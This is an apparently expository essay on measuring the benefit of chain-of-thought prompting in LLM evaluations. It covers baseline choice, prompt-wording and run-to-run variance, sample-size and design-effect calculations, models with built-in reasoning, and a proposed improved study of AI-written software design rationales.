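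The choice of baseline can have a large effect on the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate of the 36 models that Ariel and colleagues tested. They switched off its built-in reasoning and gave it 398 competition problems. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. The model had given long answers to 79% of the problems even when asked for the answer alone, so the requested baseline already included most of the benefit.

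A simple formula roughly reproduces the smaller figure:

gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced baseline

Here w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. It assumes that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and that short answers are as accurate as forced answers.

The choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most, because some models reason unprompted far more than others. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more. Switching the baseline reversed the result for 20% of pairs on school mathematics, 21% on competition mathematics and 18% on the logic and language tasks. Switching between two randomly chosen wordings with the same baseline reversed it for only 4% to 8% of pairs. Some published conclusions also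 changed. The claim that larger models gain more held in seven of eight model series on competition mathematics with the requested baseline, but in only four with the forced one.

The forced baseline is also flawed because starting a model's reply can change how it answers. One Qwen model that rarely wrote out its working scored 36.2% on competition mathematics when asked for an answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it. Ariel and colleagues recommend using the baseline that matches how a team will use the model, and reporting w with either baseline.

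Unlike a technical analysis, these tests have short answers that software can mark. A 16-token limit would be too short for a design rationale. The problem may be worse for technical analyses. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of six models and checked whether the visible answers still contained a step of inference. About 5% did for yes-or-no questions, 46% for multiple-choice questions and nearly 100% for questions with no answer options. A strict instruction to give only the answer reduced the last figure to 62%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

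All the questions without options were mathematics problems, which could explain part of the pattern. But when Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in three formats for one model, 37% of answers showed visible inference in the yes-or-no version, 87% in multiple choice and 90% without options. A request for a design rationale is open-ended, so a plain prompt for one almost certainly gets some reasoning.

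The plain prompt in the architecture study doesn't tell the model to answer without reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems with no instruction about showing their working, nearly every answer was long, and switching to the forced baseline reversed the order of half of all pairs of models. This is a reason not to rank the five models in the architecture study by how much the template helped them. The misleading share fell by 1.8 percentage points for llama3-8B and by 0.1 for gemini-1.0-pro, but gemini-1.0-pro might already have reasoned more than llama3-8B with the plain prompt.

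For technical analyses, a practical remedy is to count how many of the plain texts already contain what the special prompt asks for. Zhou and colleagues did this for drawbacks, which 16% of the plain texts discussed. If those texts had the same error rate as the template texts, the formula suggests that the template's 0.80-point reduction would have been about 0.95 points against a baseline with no drawbacks, which is a small difference. They have no such count for step-by-step reasoning, so the top row of the two-by-two table should be labeled "no prescribed steps".

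### One wording and one run

The architecture study used only one wording of each prompt, which the researchers chose using ten of the decisions that were also in the test. A different wording might have given a different result. In Ariel and colleagues' experiment, rewording the one sentence that asks for the final answer reversed the ranking in 13% of model pairs on school mathematics with the requested baseline.

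To address this, they ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn versions of the prompt and set aside another 24 to check decisions based on the first set. They also held back a fourth test, with questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, until they had finished the other analyses. The reversals appeared there too, but the correction with w failed because the answers were often long names, so length no longer indicated reasoning. The formula is therefore less general than the first three tests suggested.

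Results can also vary by chance when the prompt wording stays the same. The published figures imply that the architecture study used one text for each combination of model, decision and method. With the plain prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo matched 117 of the experts' 198 arguments, which gives its reported recall of 0.591. Several texts per decision would have produced larger totals. Zhou and colleagues don't report the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

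If every misleading argument occurred by chance, the plain prompt's count of 71 would typically vary by about 8 from run to run, twice the gap between the plain prompt and the template. The count would vary less if the models made the same mistakes every time, but a single run doesn't show whether they do.

Newer studies of software architecture suggest that the variation is considerable. In *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI*, Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner (2026) had GPT-5.1 draw two architecture diagrams for each of two industrial projects from the teams' old task descriptions. The first diagram shows the system and its surroundings, and the second builds on the first to show the system's main parts. The researchers ran the whole process ten times per project with a near-zero temperature and a fixed random seed, which should make the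 output as repeatable as possible.

The table gives the standard deviation of each count as a percentage of its average.

| | First diagram | Second diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Elements, project A | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Elements, project B | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| Connections, project A | 16.8% | 26.4% |
| Connections, project B | 33.0% | 38.3% |

For project B, the first diagram had 7 connections in one run and 18 in another, partly because the model sometimes drew a request and its response as one connection and sometimes as two. Arguments in a design rationale can likewise be counted as one or several. These figures measure the size of the diagrams, not their errors, and are a rough guide at best because they come from only two projects.

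The variation was larger in the second diagram every time. Storck and colleagues attribute this to small differences in the first step that carry over into the next. Differences could build up the same way among the architecture study's agents, which pass their work along a chain of five. However, da Silva and Gama found the opposite when they ran three methods three times each on five meeting transcripts. The plain prompt was the least stable, sometimes merging unrelated decisions or turning a passing comment into a decision. Their agents produced steadier results, probably because one of them checks the list of decisions before the others write anything. Storck and colleagues' process checks only the format of the output.

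Prompting methods can differ in how much their results vary as well as in their average error rates. A single run of each could make the less stable method look better or worse than it is.

Some researchers deal with chance by averaging over a large amount of generated text. In *Context Matters*, Gupta, Dhar and colleagues (2026) generated more than 80,000 architecture decision records. Software scored the records by their similarity to ones developers had written, which works at that scale but doesn't show whether an argument is wrong. The length of the records also varied with the background supplied in the prompt. Given only a title, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an average of 1,123 tokens per record, but this fell to 680 when the prompt included the project's three most recent records. For Qwen3-235B, the average rose from 680 to 738. Two studies that use the same prompting method but supply different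 background could easily report different error rates.

When people have to label the technical analyses, a compromise is to generate two extra analyses for some of the decisions. This wouldn't make the main comparison much more precise, but it would show how much of a difference between prompts could come from variation between runs.

### Rare errors about the same decisions

When only about 3% of arguments are misleading, a comparison needs a lot of arguments. The usual formula for the number required per method is:

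n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two misleading shares. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For the plain prompt and the template:

n = 7.84 × (0.0302 + 0.0227) / 0.00797² ≈ 6,500

The architecture study had 2,275 arguments from the plain prompt and 2,883 from the template, which gave it only about a 41% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.80 points. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that the template doesn't work. The agents' effect is about twice as large and takes only around 1,500 arguments per method to detect, so it is clear in the same data.

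At 4.55 arguments per text, 6,500 arguments from the plain prompt would take about 1,430 analyses, compared with 500 in the study.

The formula also assumes that the arguments are independent, which they aren't when five models analyse the same 100 decisions. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of arguments per decision, and ρ measures how much more alike arguments about the same decision are than arguments about different decisions. With each prompt, the five models together wrote about 26 arguments per decision. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 25 × 0.05 = 2.25, and the comparison would need about 14,600 arguments per method.

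That figure would apply if each prompt had its own set of decisions. But the architecture study used the same decisions for both prompts. A confusing problem raises the error rate with both the plain prompt and the template, so much of its effect cancels out when researchers compare the two. If it raised both rates equally, 6,500 would be about right. The clustering that doesn't cancel comes from misunderstandings within a single text and from decisions where the template helps much more than usual. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect for design rationales.

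Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by using a bootstrap. For the architecture study, a program would draw 100 decisions at random from the original 100 with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out, and include every text about each decision drawn. It would then calculate the difference in the misleading share and repeat the process a few thousand times. The spread of those differences reflects the clustering. Zhou and colleagues published their labels, so anyone could do this.

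Testing both prompts on the same tasks can still be inconclusive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a four-step prompt with a standard one on nine models planning experiments, and calculated bootstrap intervals for the paired differences. Predictive reasoning scores were higher with the four-step prompt for all nine models, but the intervals for accuracy were too wide to show either that the four-step prompt improved accuracy or that the two prompts were equally accurate.

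A study can gain precision with fewer arguments by choosing decisions that produce more errors. Decisions that developers later reversed would be harder to defend truthfully than the endorsed ones in the architecture study. If the misleading shares were four times as high, at 12.5% and 9.3%, detecting the same proportional reduction would take only about 1,500 arguments per method. The results would then describe difficult decisions, where a good analysis is more useful to a team.

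### Models that reason without being told to

The five models in the architecture study wrote their reasoning, if any, into the text that reviewers read. Many current models instead reason before they answer. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off. A researcher who gave such a model the plain prompt and the template would be comparing two texts that both follow a long chain of reasoning. Equal error rates could mean that reasoning in steps doesn't help, or that the model had already done it before answering the plain prompt.

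Chain-of-thought prompting and built-in reasoning aren't interchangeable either. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models whose built-in reasoning can be switched on or off, seven of them from the Qwen family. On school mathematics, the models averaged 56.6% with the requested baseline, 95.5% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 84.6% with built-in reasoning. Built-in reasoning scored lower than the prompt mainly because 11.4% of its answers reached the length limit of about 30,000 tokens and counted as wrong. Models that rarely hit the limit did about as well with either method. A length limit can distort a comparison when it affects one method much more than the other.

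Switching reasoning off, where a provider still allows it, doesn't solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models that Lei and colleagues tested, still wrote out visible reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to questions without answer options. The forced baseline requires an interface that lets researchers write the start of the model's reply, and it doesn't suit long texts.

Researchers can instead vary the amount of built-in reasoning separately from the prompt. With the same prompts each time, they can run an open-weight model with its reasoning on and off, and a flagship model at its lowest and highest effort settings. For models that always reason, the instruction to take steps may change little more than the layout of the answer. The request for drawbacks is still a real difference between prompts, because a model's reasoning can cover the overhead of exchanging data between processes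 and its analysis can still omit it if the prompt didn't ask for balance.

Testing newer models also requires more recent decisions than those in the architecture study. GitHub is probably a better source than Stack Overflow, because Zhou and colleagues used only 50 of the more than 10,000 results from their GitHub search.

### A better comparison

A study that addresses all these problems could start with 270 decisions made after the newest model's training data ended, including some that developers later reversed. Two current models would analyse every decision with each of the four prompts in the two-by-two table. One would be an open-weight model with its built-in reasoning switched off, and the other a flagship model at its default setting. Every prompt would ask for six arguments.

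This produces 270 × 2 × 4 = 2,160 texts with 12,960 arguments. Half of the arguments come from prompts that ask for drawbacks and half from prompts that don't, so the comparison uses 6,480 arguments per side. The same arguments also divide evenly into those with and without prescribed steps, so the same labels can be used to estimate both effects with roughly the sample size that the formula requires. Testing whether the steps change the effect of asking for drawbacks would require about four times as many arguments to detect an interaction as large as either main effect. Separate results for each model would also be less precise.

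The researchers would use three wordings of each of the four prompts. They would choose the wordings using other decisions, then randomly assign 90 decisions to each wording. Running 30 of the decisions a second time would add 240 texts and show how much the error rates vary by chance. Before anyone reads the texts, the researchers would decide which comparison is the main one and how to split a sentence into arguments. Two reviewers who don't know which prompt produced each text would label the same sample, which would contain enough misleading arguments to measure their agreement. They would also record which texts mention drawbacks when the prompt didn't ask for them. The final analysis would resample whole decisions.

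The comparison could include the agents on a smaller scale, since their effect seems to be larger. It would need to test them against a version without web search, a version without the reviewer, and a plain prompt followed by one round of revision.

Most of the effort would go into labelling. Kabir and colleagues needed about 216 hours to label 517 programming answers, or about 25 minutes each. At that pace, one reviewer would need about 1,000 hours for the 2,400 texts. About 500 texts would be enough for the main comparison if the harder decisions quadrupled the share of misleading texts and asking for drawbacks reduced it by the same proportion as the template did. One person could label those in roughly 210 hours.
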